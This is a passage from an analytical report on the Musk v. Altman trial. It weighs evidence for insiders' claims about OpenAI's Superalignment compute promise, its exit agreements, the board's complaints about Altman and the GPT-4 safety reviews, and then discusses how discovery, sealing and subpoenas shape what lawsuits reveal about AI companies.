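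That may be a tenth or less of what OpenAI promised, depending on how the promise is read. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. A team receiving 1% to 2% was getting between a fifth and two-fifths of its share if OpenAI meant 5% a year, and was on schedule under the loosest reading. The promise also referred to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while The New Yorker's percentage may refer to a total that had since grown.

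OpenAI could therefore have argued in May 2024 that it still had more than three years to deliver, though the argument would have been weak because the company had just dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power. To keep the promise after that, OpenAI would have had to count safety work done elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and a reply from the company to The New Yorker's figure is hard to find. Altman and Brockman answered Leike's posts, thanking him and writing that safety work would concentrate on testing models under development, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. The passages Kahn quoted do not mention the 20%. The change of emphasis might explain why the team lost out, since its whole purpose was to prepare for models that did not yet exist.

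OpenAI's quarterly budgets and the team's rejected requests would show how much computing power the team received, but coverage of the lawsuit mentions no such records among the exhibits. Several people with first-hand knowledge testified, including Sutskever, who had led the team, and Murati, who had helped decide on its requests. Reports of Sutskever's and Murati's testimony mention no question about the promise.

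OpenAI's lawyers tried to get Rosie Campbell to agree that AI development needed huge amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She accepted that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Local News Matters. Her answer was about OpenAI's need for Microsoft, not about how the company allocated the computing power it had.

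Leike's complaint was almost certainly among the posts that Musk's lawyers offered as evidence and Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay in an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The lawyers had offered the posts to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn earlier, not to prove that OpenAI had neglected safety. She rejected that purpose too, because Musk had already said that he concluded OpenAI had turned commercial, and hired lawyers to look into it, in 2023.

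The team probably got far less than an even share of the promised computing power. Six anonymous people told Kahn so, and their reasons for anonymity are relevant here. The New Yorker reached a similar conclusion two years later, though some of the same people may have spoken to both.

### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources said they feared for their jobs, their equity, or both. Equity was a large part of what OpenAI paid its staff, and employees who left had to sign a separation agreement to be sure of keeping it. OpenAI told employees they would lose the equity if they refused to sign. The agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI and from acknowledging that the ban existed. If they broke the agreement, the company could take back equity they had already earned.

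The news site Vox revealed these terms in mid-May 2024, the same week that Leike resigned. Within days, Altman wrote on X that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. He said the company was already changing its paperwork and invited worried former employees to contact him. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, some of them signed by Altman. By the end of the month, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism.

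So reporters established the facts from leaked papers, and OpenAI changed course in about a week. Musk had not yet filed his second lawsuit. A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its documents on Altman's firing only in July 2025, 11 months after the suit was filed.

Whether Altman had known remained in dispute. The lawsuit gave former employees a chance to raise the question. On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to hear from 12 of them, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). They wanted to submit an amicus brief, in which outsiders to a case offer the judge their views. They mainly argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots.

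One of the 12 called Altman "a person of low integrity" and wrote that he had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements. Goldman attributes the first phrase to one person, though some summaries attribute these words to the whole group. A former employee can know first-hand what Altman told the staff, but would also have to know what Altman knew to show that he lied. Statements in amicus briefs are also not subject to cross-examination.

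The signed documents are better evidence. They make it hard to accept that Altman had no way of knowing about the provision, though executives do sign long legal papers without reading every clause. Emails between him and the people who drafted the agreements could settle the matter, but none appeared in coverage of the trial. Musk's lawyer spent much of Altman's cross-examination on his honesty, yet it is hard to find a report of any question about the agreements.

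Until May 2024, former employees who spoke openly about Q* or the Superalignment team risked losing a great deal of money under the exit agreements. The small number of named witnesses from that period is therefore poor evidence that little was wrong.

### Why the case left these claims out

Discovery covers only material relevant to the legal claims. Magistrate Judge Hixson ruled in July 2025 that Altman's firing was relevant, according to *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025).

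Lawyers still argued about how far that ruling went. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked how often the directors had visited the office and whether he considered them experts in AI safety. Sutskever's lawyer called the questions a waste of time, objecting that the judge had found the firing relevant, but not the process that led to it or how engaged the directors were.

The exit agreements and the Superalignment promise were further from Musk's claims. The agreements were between OpenAI and its employees and did not involve anything Musk had been told. OpenAI promised the 20% in July 2023, almost three years after he stopped paying its rent, so the promise could not have persuaded him to donate. Musk might have argued that denying a safety team the computing power it was promised showed OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. That argument would probably have justified demanding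 the computing budgets, but the coverage gives no sign that his lawyers demanded them.

Gonzalez Rogers also limited what Stuart Russell could tell the jury. At a hearing on 13 March 2026, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer objected to Russell's estimate that the risk of an existential disaster from AGI was 1% to 3% a year over ten years. Over the whole decade, that is about 10% to 26%. The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for their families.

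Russell had proposed to give four opinions. In her order of 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers allowed three of them:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more work on how to control it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider disruption.
- Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.

She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them. It relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, and Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt those estimates as his own. She wrote that an expert may not simply pass on what others have said, and that the danger of prejudice outweighed the value of the evidence.

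On 30 April, the judge banned talk of "extinction" and "catastrophe", as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported, and she told the lawyers that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. She also warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to ABC News. When Russell testified on 4 May, he spoke about cybersecurity threats and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* observed that his testimony did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken any particular founding commitment.

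The ruling made the Q* letter and the Superalignment promise harder to raise at trial. The letter reportedly warned of a threat to humanity, and a lawyer could hardly explain why the 20% mattered without describing the disaster the team was supposed to prevent. But the ruling doesn't explain why both subjects are missing from the published depositions, because lawyers had questioned Sutskever, Toner and McCauley the year before.

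The more likely the case was to turn up evidence for a claim, the more the lack of it counts against the claim. A letter that helped cause the firing should have been among the documents that Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce, and Musk's lawyers had every reason to use it. It never surfaced, which is a reason to doubt the Reuters account, but only a small one, since most documents from discovery stay confidential. The absence of the computing budgets means much less, because nobody is known to have asked for them. The exit agreements hardly came up at trial, although OpenAI had admitted two years earlier that they were real.

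## The six cases compared: strength of support and length of delay

In May 2024, leaked papers proved the claim about OpenAI's exit agreements, almost independently of the lawsuit. The other claims depended more on the lawsuit, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

The table uses the five grades introduced at the start of the report: 1 for support from a record made at the time, 2 for support from another first-hand witness under oath, 3 for repetition under oath, 4 for contradicted and 5 for not tested. The last two columns show the number of months from the event to the first public account, and from that account to the release of the evidence listed.

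| Claim | Who made it, and when | Best evidence | Grade | Contradicted or left in doubt | Event to account | Account to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to be only a charity | Musk, February 2024 | His 2017 emails on controlling a for-profit | 4 | The claim itself | 77 | 10 |
| His co-founders were not candid with him in autumn 2017 | Musk, August 2024 | Brockman's notes, November 2017 | 1 | OpenAI's statement that its wish for a for-profit "was not a secret" | 81 | 17 |
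| They refused his terms to stop one person controlling AGI | OpenAI, March 2024 | Brockman and Sutskever's email, September 2017 | 1 | That this was their only reason | 78 | 8 |
| Products gained priority | Leike, May 2024 | Murati's 2022 notes on a revenue target | 1 | Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Safety suffered as a result | Leike, May 2024 | Campbell's testimony | 2, weakly | Nothing | No single date | 24 |
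| Nobody told the board about ChatGPT's launch | Toner, May 2024 | McCauley's deposition | 2 | Only its importance | 18 | 20 |
| Altman did not tell the board he owned the Startup Fund | Toner, May 2024 | Toner's deposition | 3 | Nothing; Altman admits holding the fund | No single date | 20 |
| Altman misreported McCauley's view of Toner's seat | Toner, May 2024 | McCauley's deposition | 2 for her view only | Whether he lied or someone misunderstood | 7 | 20 |
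| Altman wrongly said the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | Toner, May 2024, in general terms | McCauley's deposition | 2 for the complaint, 5 for its truth | Nothing | 15 to 17 | 20 |
| Altman did not disclose an unreviewed test in India | Toner, May 2024, in general terms | McCauley's deposition | 2 | Nothing | Undated | 20 |
| Altman misreported legal advice on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Toner, May 2024, in general terms | Murati's deposition | 2 | The claim by Musk's lawyer that the model had no review | 6 | 24 |
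| Altman was not "consistently candid" | The board, November 2023 | Sutskever's deposition | 2 | Some of what Sutskever thought he knew | No single date | 24 |
| A letter about a dangerous breakthrough helped cause the firing | Two unnamed people, November 2023 | None | 5 | That the letter was a main cause | 0 | Nothing released |
| The Superalignment team got far less than 20% of computing power | Six unnamed people, May 2024 | None in the case | 5 | Nothing | 10 | Nothing released |
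| Exit agreements threatened employees' equity | Vox, May 2024 | Leaked company papers | 5 in the case, proved outside it | Altman's statement that he had not known | No single date | Under 1 |

### How to count the delays

The figures count calendar months and ignore days. Toner described the ChatGPT launch in May 2024, 18 months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. The court released McCauley's answer 20 months later, in January 2026. The public therefore waited 38 months after the launch for sworn support from a second director.

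OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, six months before Toner's interview. Altman must have spoken to Murati about the review before the announcement, so their conversation took place at least six months before the interview. Jurors watched Murati's answer in May 2026, 24 months after the interview, which makes the total delay at least 30 months. Matching her answer to Toner's account is generous to Toner, who complained about safety processes without naming a model. Sutskever's deposition had made the Turbo allegation public in November 2025, 18 months after the interview, but he only knew what Murati had told him.

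The six 20-month figures in the last column all measure the same delay. Leike and Toner both spoke in May 2024, and the court released the main evidence on their claims together in January 2026, so a different release date would have changed all six figures.

The long gaps for the founders' quarrel also overstate how long Musk kept quiet, because he aired part of his grievance more than three years before he sued. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", according to The Verge.

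### Events, motives and character

The court record supported claims about particular events more strongly than claims about why people acted. Altman's side has not disputed that the outside directors heard nothing about ChatGPT's launch beforehand, and Altman agrees that the Startup Fund was in his name. He replied to the former directors, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He thereby denied intending to deceive them but did not dispute the events Toner described.

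Questions about character produced even less that a reader can check. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to Bloomberg Government. Molo pointed out that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, and Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

The main exception is Brockman, whose wish for a billion dollars is strongly supported by his own notes and testimony. Heath published the part of Brockman's deposition in which a lawyer asked him about the billion-dollar line in his notes. Brockman called the money a "secondary consideration" after the mission. When the lawyer, who had little to go on besides the notes, pressed him further, he said he "definitely had as a motivation" the possibility of reaching $1 billion.

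Toner's theory that Altman wanted D'Angelo off the board because D'Angelo had become a more active director may be just as true, but nobody has produced a private note in which Altman says so. Motives are harder to confirm than events because usually only the person who had the motive knows it firsthand, and that person has good reason to describe it kindly. Claims about motives therefore score badly on any scale like this one, and a low grade is weak evidence that an insider guessed wrong.

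### Documents and testimony

Documents changed what was known about OpenAI more than testimony did. The former directors' testimony mostly confirmed what Toner had already said, while the emails and notes overturned parts of both sides' stories about the founding. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that, in the trial's first week, OpenAI's lawyer showed documents that contradicted Musk's testimony while he was still on the stand.

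Documents also revealed things that no insider had alleged. During the weekend after the firing, when Microsoft was discussing hiring most of OpenAI's staff, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares or $29 billion with them. Heath calculated from this that Sutskever's stake was worth $4 billion when he voted to fire Altman, which makes it hard to argue that he did it for the money.

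But the comparison is a little unfair to testimony, because the lawyers had far more documents on some subjects than on others. The exhibits that The Verge listed from the first three days of releases are mostly from 2015 to 2020, and none concerns the safety reviews of GPT-4. Jurors had to rely more on witnesses to learn about the firing. Bloomberg's column *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) said on 11 May that there had been no "smoking-gun document" so far. The judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

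One document from the weekend of the firing does support the directors' account. In a statement that Sunday, quoted by Field, they blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", which they said had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Toner therefore did not invent this reason for the podcast six months later. However, the statement falls short of grade 1, which requires a record from before anyone expected a lawsuit. In his texts to Murati that night, Altman was already wondering whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

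### Whose account needed more correction

Musk's account of the founding needed the most outright correction. One correction came from the emails about a for-profit. Another was to his claim that he had donated about $100 million, which became $38 million in court. His own staff already had figures in August 2017, when, according to The Verge's list, Birchall confirmed that Musk had given $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017.

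OpenAI's statements were more often incomplete than false. For example, it published the founders' worry about one man controlling AGI but left out Brockman's interest in the money. Altman's remarks about his own stake were also incomplete. In October 2022 he texted Musk that he had no equity in OpenAI "and never have". At the trial he confirmed that he holds an indirect stake through Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government reported. Both statements can be true if he meant shares in his own name, but Musk would not have learned about the indirect stake from that text.

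The former directors' claims about specific events needed the least correction, but those claims also faced an easier test. Lawyers confronted Musk and Brockman with hundreds of their own old messages and had far fewer to show Toner and McCauley. Lawyers examined Sutskever's evidence on this subject more closely than any other insider's, and he had to admit that he had not known some of what he wrote.

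### What an oath adds

For eight of the fifteen claims, the best evidence is testimony, so it matters how reliable sworn testimony is. The risk of prosecution for perjury tends to make witnesses more careful, as it did with Murati. A lawyer asked her whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had perceived that Altman was not candid, truthful or honest with her. After a very long pause she answered, "Not always," which is much milder than most headlines about her testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reproduces the exchange from courtroom notes by the reporter Mike Isaac.

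Cross-examination adds a second check because the other side can compare a witness's testimony with their earlier statements. ABC7 News reported that Eddy, while questioning Zilis, repeatedly read from Zilis's deposition where Eddy thought the answers differed.

Neither check helps much with an honest mistake. A witness who sincerely misremembers a conversation isn't committing perjury, and will repeat the mistake with confidence. One example is OpenAI's claim that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI. Altman told the jury that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died, and that Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Because Altman was under oath, he is less likely to have made the story up, and he added a detail that Brockman and Sutskever could confirm or deny. But his testimony is still a memory of a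 conversation nearly nine years earlier, which is much weaker evidence than a note written that evening by someone else in the room.

### Two sources, or one source twice

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a reader starts at odds of 1 to 1 that an executive misreported a lawyer's advice, and a witness is four times as likely to report this if it happened as if it did not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own factor.

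| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 1 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent witnesses | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two sources who share one informant | 1 × 4 × 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One witness, who then repeats the claim under oath | 1 × 4 × 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| One witness and an independent message from the time | 1 × 4 × 10 | 40 to 1 | 98% |

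When two sources share an informant, the second adds no support (a factor of 1) because both would tell the same story whether the informant was right or wrong. The claim has a 6% chance of being false if the witnesses are independent and a 20% chance if they share an informant.

The GPT-4 Turbo case is close to the shared-informant case. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all testified under oath about what Altman supposedly said, but Sutskever and McCauley very probably got it from Murati. Counting them as three independent witnesses would give odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, on evidence that justifies 80%. The screenshots McCauley remembered might justify the higher figure.

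Most real pairs of witnesses fall between these extremes. On the broader complaint that Altman told people different things, Murati and Sutskever each had their own dealings with him, but they had also discussed him with each other for a long time. The second account should therefore get a factor between 1 and 4, though nobody can say exactly what it should be.

### Who was "creating chaos"?

Press reports of testimony are second-hand, and two of them conflict over whom Murati was criticising in her recorded deposition, which jurors watched on 6 May 2026. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that day that she had described Altman as "creating chaos". Six days later, Bloomberg Government reported that she had recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives.

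Reuters is almost certainly right. Business Insider, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, reported that Murati said her issue with Altman was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos." The quotation itself includes his name, which makes a mix-up much less likely. Murati had also made the same complaint in nearly the same words three and a half years before the trial, in a September 2022 document. Field reports that it said "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn."

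A writer may have attached the phrase to the wrong man while condensing an earlier article. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), published on 8 May, covered criticism of both men, including testimony about Musk's temper, and the later report links to it.

Even the reports that agree on the name differ on the wording. Reuters reports that Murati worried Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Business Insider's wording is "a completely different thing", which is a weaker accusation because a manager can tell two people different things without contradicting himself. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also uses "the opposite", but it reprinted the Reuters story, so it counts as the same source.

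Press reports also gave two versions of Toner's evidence on ChatGPT. Lopatto reported that Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. Business Insider reported that she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both reports could describe parts of the same events, and in both she heard about the launch from someone other than Altman.

Reporters mostly worked from notes. The court offered live audio from 4 May, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), but it banned recording. The definitive source for Murati's words is the video or the transcript that lawyers had to supply on the day they played it, so an argument that depends on "opposite" rather than "different" is best checked against one of them.

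### What the lawyers chose to show

Each side's lawyers chose what the public would learn about the other side. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyers used private texts and emails to present Musk as hungry for power and as an early supporter of a for-profit. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had also released the emails that show him trying to become chief executive. According to Axios, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman with his former colleagues' testimony and with older criticism from his career.

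The order of the trial made this worse for anyone following the news. OpenAI began calling its witnesses only in the third week, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. By then the former directors' complaints had been in the headlines for days. OpenAI's first witness, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members", though his evidence covers only the period after the firing.

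The grades also depend on which claims reached court. Lawyers prefer allegations that a witness or a document can support, and they probably dropped weaker ones long before trial. The claims that reached court may therefore be the best documented ones, so the number of 1s and 2s in the table is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's insiders are right in general. However, the exit agreements hardly came up, despite being well documented, because they had little to do with Musk's case.

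The table also reflects a selection of witnesses. Reports of testimony from D'Angelo about the Startup Fund, or from Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, are hard to find, and either man's evidence could change a grade.

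## What a lawsuit can and cannot do as a check on AI companies

A record of what the Deployment Safety Board approved would settle more about GPT-4 than any of the testimony did. If one exists, it is probably on a server at OpenAI or Microsoft. A lawsuit could make it public, but any one of eight obstacles could keep it secret.

### From a company server to a court file

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a personal injury, so someone who is merely worried about AI cannot sue over a skipped safety review. The state attorney general normally acts when a charity breaks its promises. Musk sought relator status, which is permission to sue on the state's behalf, but California's attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). He went ahead on his own behalf, as a donor who could afford years of legal fees.

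The claim then has to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint would not justify a lawsuit even if it were true. Plaintiffs have to supply specific facts at this stage, which is hard when most of the facts are in the defendant's files. Musk's racketeering claims failed because he gave too little detail about the alleged pattern of wrongdoing. His company xAI sued OpenAI separately over trade secrets. In June 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint without letting xAI rewrite it, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

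Next comes relevance. Rule 26(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a demand to be proportional to the needs of the case as well as relevant to a claim or defence. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, lists the six factors that judges weigh:

- the importance of the issues
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
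- whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit

The safety board's record would probably have passed this test, because McCauley named the reviews among her reasons for firing Altman and the court had ruled that the firing was relevant. Technical evidence is harder to get. In January 2026, a magistrate judge in Texas ruled that OpenAI did not have to give Musk's companies its source code in their lawsuit over the use of ChatGPT in Apple products, according to *Federal Magistrate Judge Denies Musk X Entities Access To OpenAI Source Code* (Mealey's, 2026).

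The document also has to exist and be obtainable. Companies must preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but that duty does not cover what someone deleted earlier. Sutskever's disappearing email survived only because people had kept copies. Employees may also discuss work on personal accounts. In the New York copyright case, OpenAI argued that it did not control its employees' private messages on X, because California law bars employers from asking for access to them. The judge ordered OpenAI to produce some of the messages anyway, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang*.

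Privilege protects confidential legal advice even when it is relevant. This matters for GPT-4 Turbo, where the main question is what the legal department told Altman. If Jason Kwon wrote down legal advice about the review, OpenAI could probably have withheld it. Sending a copy of a safety test to a lawyer would not make the test privileged, but OpenAI could still make the other side ask the court for it.

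Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit do not automatically become public. Under Rule 5(d), the parties do not file discovery material with the court until they use it in the case. Rule 26(c) requires "good cause" for a protective order, but in large cases the two sides often agree on a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents confidential. Zambrano cites some evidence that courts grant such orders too often.

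But protective orders also help lawyers get documents. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but it failed to explain how its users were at risk when a protective order covered the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Without that protection, the judge would have had a much stronger reason to refuse.

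### Sealing and settlement

Once a lawyer files a document in court, the public has a presumed right to read it. Federal courts in the western states follow the Ninth Circuit's test from *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), which requires anyone who wants to seal a filing to give "compelling reasons" that outweigh the public's interest in access. Protecting a trade secret can be reason enough, but the court in *Apple Inc. v. Rivos Inc* (2024) explained that embarrassment, self-incrimination or the risk of more lawsuits is not enough by itself.

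The Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Seal* applies this strict test to filings that are more than "tangentially related to the merits". To seal discovery material attached to a side dispute, such as one over scheduling, a party only needs to show good cause. The safety board's record would therefore be easier to keep secret in a side dispute than in a motion about whether OpenAI broke its charitable duties.

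OpenAI could still argue that the record contained trade secrets, or technical details that would help someone misuse a model. That might justify blacking out parts of it, but probably not how the board voted. In a copyright case against Meta, the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Seal* refused to seal four exhibits in full and invited the company to propose narrower redactions.

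Before the trial, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about his politics, possible ketamine use, a 2017 visit to the Burning Man festival and his relationship with Zilis. In a March 2026 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she denied most of the requests to seal the related papers and let Musk black out one sentence. She barred questions about ketamine because the defendants could not point to other evidence that he had used it. Anyone can still read about the subject in her order, so a court file can make an unsupported suggestion public even when the judge considers it unfit for trial.

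Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers closed a hearing to the public two weeks before the trial without giving a reason.

A settlement can end a lawsuit at any stage. Zambrano cites an estimate that 50% to 80% of US cases settle. If Musk had settled in December 2025, nobody would have testified at trial, and the evidence the court released in January might have stayed sealed. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he was rich enough to refuse almost any offer and was suing a competitor. An injured user or a dismissed employee would find it much harder to turn down money in exchange for silence.

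Outsiders can sometimes get court records unsealed when neither side is trying to release them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's defamation suit in Georgia, a legal clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal part of the file. Neither side objected, and the judge granted the request in *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), finding that no one had shown a harm to privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest.

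### Why a losing lawsuit can still inform the public

Before Musk sued, legal scholars had argued that a lawsuit can inform the public whoever wins it. In *Reputation Through Litigation*, Shapira (2016) argues that when bad news about a company first breaks, the public overreacts to some misconduct and underreacts to the rest. A lawsuit then provides a "second opinion", with evidence about what managers knew, when they knew it, and whether a failure was an isolated mistake or part of the company's culture. Toner's complaint about ChatGPT's launch raised that last question.

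Shapira also argues that the process of a lawsuit matters more than its result. Bankers Trust, a large American bank, won a series of legal battles, but the evidence exposed a culture of taking advantage of others and badly damaged its reputation. Even a case that ends in a settlement can inform the public if the evidence comes out first. The reputation of Texaco, an oil company, suffered when the press reported on a tape of racial slurs that had emerged in discovery.

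Zambrano, a law professor at Stanford, argues that discovery gives private plaintiffs something like a government agency's power to investigate. US agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission can demand a company's documents, but Congress also relies on private plaintiffs to enforce many laws, including those on employment discrimination and competition. Zambrano adds that discovery can deter misconduct and that other companies can learn from what it reveals.

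Shapira's main example is a lawsuit in which Disney's shareholders challenged its board over an executive's pay. Disney won, but discovery produced more than 9,000 pages of transcripts, business records and letters, and the board later replaced the chief executive and reformed how it ran the company. But Shapira also points out that the judge directed his harshest criticism at six people who had left Disney or were leaving, which helped the company present the problem as part of its past.

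*Musk v. Altman* supports the claim that a losing lawsuit can inform the public, but it is much less clear that the information changes what companies do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the testimony about Altman's honesty had hurt him, but that OpenAI was still on course for what could be one of the largest stock market launches in history. Unlike the people the Disney judge criticised, Altman still runs his company.

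Zambrano's theory also fits the case imperfectly. He limits it to laws that Congress chose to have private plaintiffs enforce, but Musk was trying to enforce the terms of a charitable gift. Nobody had given Musk the job of checking OpenAI's safety reviews, and his lawyers had no duty to pursue them.

One objection to relying on lawsuits for information is cost. Critics compare the price of discovery with the amount in dispute, but Zambrano thinks it is fairer to compare it with what an agency would spend to investigate the same conduct. Neither side has much evidence. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) warns that people fill the gaps in what they know about discovery with a few memorable examples. Musk's case could easily become one of those examples, although few plaintiffs have his money or motive. In July 2025 Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides in what Law360 quoted as an "over-litigated"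 suit.

Another objection is that the press, like the lawyers, is selective. Shapira notes that news organisations favour what attracts an audience. Altman's texts with a former OpenAI executive inspired parody songs, while the question of which GPT-4 enhancements had passed review got very little attention.

Fear of discovery can also change what people write down. Zambrano acknowledges that discovery can embarrass companies over legal conduct, and that they may then avoid useful activities that merely look bad. This is a risk for safety work, which depends on employees describing how their product could fail. If OpenAI's lawyers told researchers to put fewer of those warnings in writing, plaintiffs in the next lawsuit would find less evidence, and the company might also miss dangers it would otherwise have caught.

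### The tobacco documents

The lawsuits against the tobacco industry are the best example of litigation exposing what companies knew. Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954 and almost always lost. In 1994 someone leaked about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson to a professor in San Francisco. Minnesota sued the industry the same year and settled in May 1998, after months of trial, for more than $6 billion. Zambrano reports that the state also set up a public depository with over 35 million pages from the case. Other plaintiffs used those documents to build their own cases at much lower cost. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the industry's internal papers when she found that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking.

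OpenAI's documents have begun to move between lawsuits in a similar way. In January 2026 the New York Times and other copyright plaintiffs asked for Sutskever's two memos and the depositions from Musk's case. They wanted the memo about Brockman before questioning him on 29 January, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang gives OpenAI until midnight tonight to object* (2026). MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over deposition transcripts. The transcripts went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, whereas the Minnesota depository was open to everyone.

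The January 2026 release was also far smaller than Minnesota's. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* puts it at thousands of pages, against tens of millions for Minnesota. Minnesota was a state trying to recover the cost of treating sick smokers and had a public reason to keep the papers open, while Musk had no duty to the public to do so.

Tobacco plaintiffs could also compare the industry's documents with decades of medical research on smoking and cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that the GPT-4 releases hurt anyone, so OpenAI's documents would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company knew about it. Cigarettes also changed slowly, so a memo from the 1960s was still relevant in the 1990s, whereas OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times by the time jurors heard about its reviews in 2026.

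Memos don't contain some of the most important evidence about an AI system. An outside expert might need to run the model or see test results that would be dangerous to publish. For example, if a model gave instructions for making a weapon, those instructions shouldn't go in a depository open to everyone.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Defendants can use discovery too, including against their critics. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI safety policy, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in August 2025. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston on the evening of 19 August. Johnston is the only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI.

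At least seven nonprofits said OpenAI had subpoenaed them. It demanded donor information and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, a summary of press coverage. Six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh, evidently Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's side but denied any contact with him. OpenAI also asked The Midas Project for its communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

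Kwon said the company wanted to know who was funding its new critics and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He said Encode had involved itself in the case by siding with Musk, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Encode had also backed SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said the company had only suggested ways to align it with other standards.

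The groups said OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. Johnston said The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if OpenAI had asked. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Being refused insurance could do more damage to an organisation with one employee than the demand for documents. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

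OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk had paid for a brief filed in his case. It had much less reason to demand a small group's contacts with journalists, because that demand could expose insiders who had spoken in confidence to the group or to the press. A question about funding from Musk or Meta would have covered most of what Kwon said the company wanted to know.

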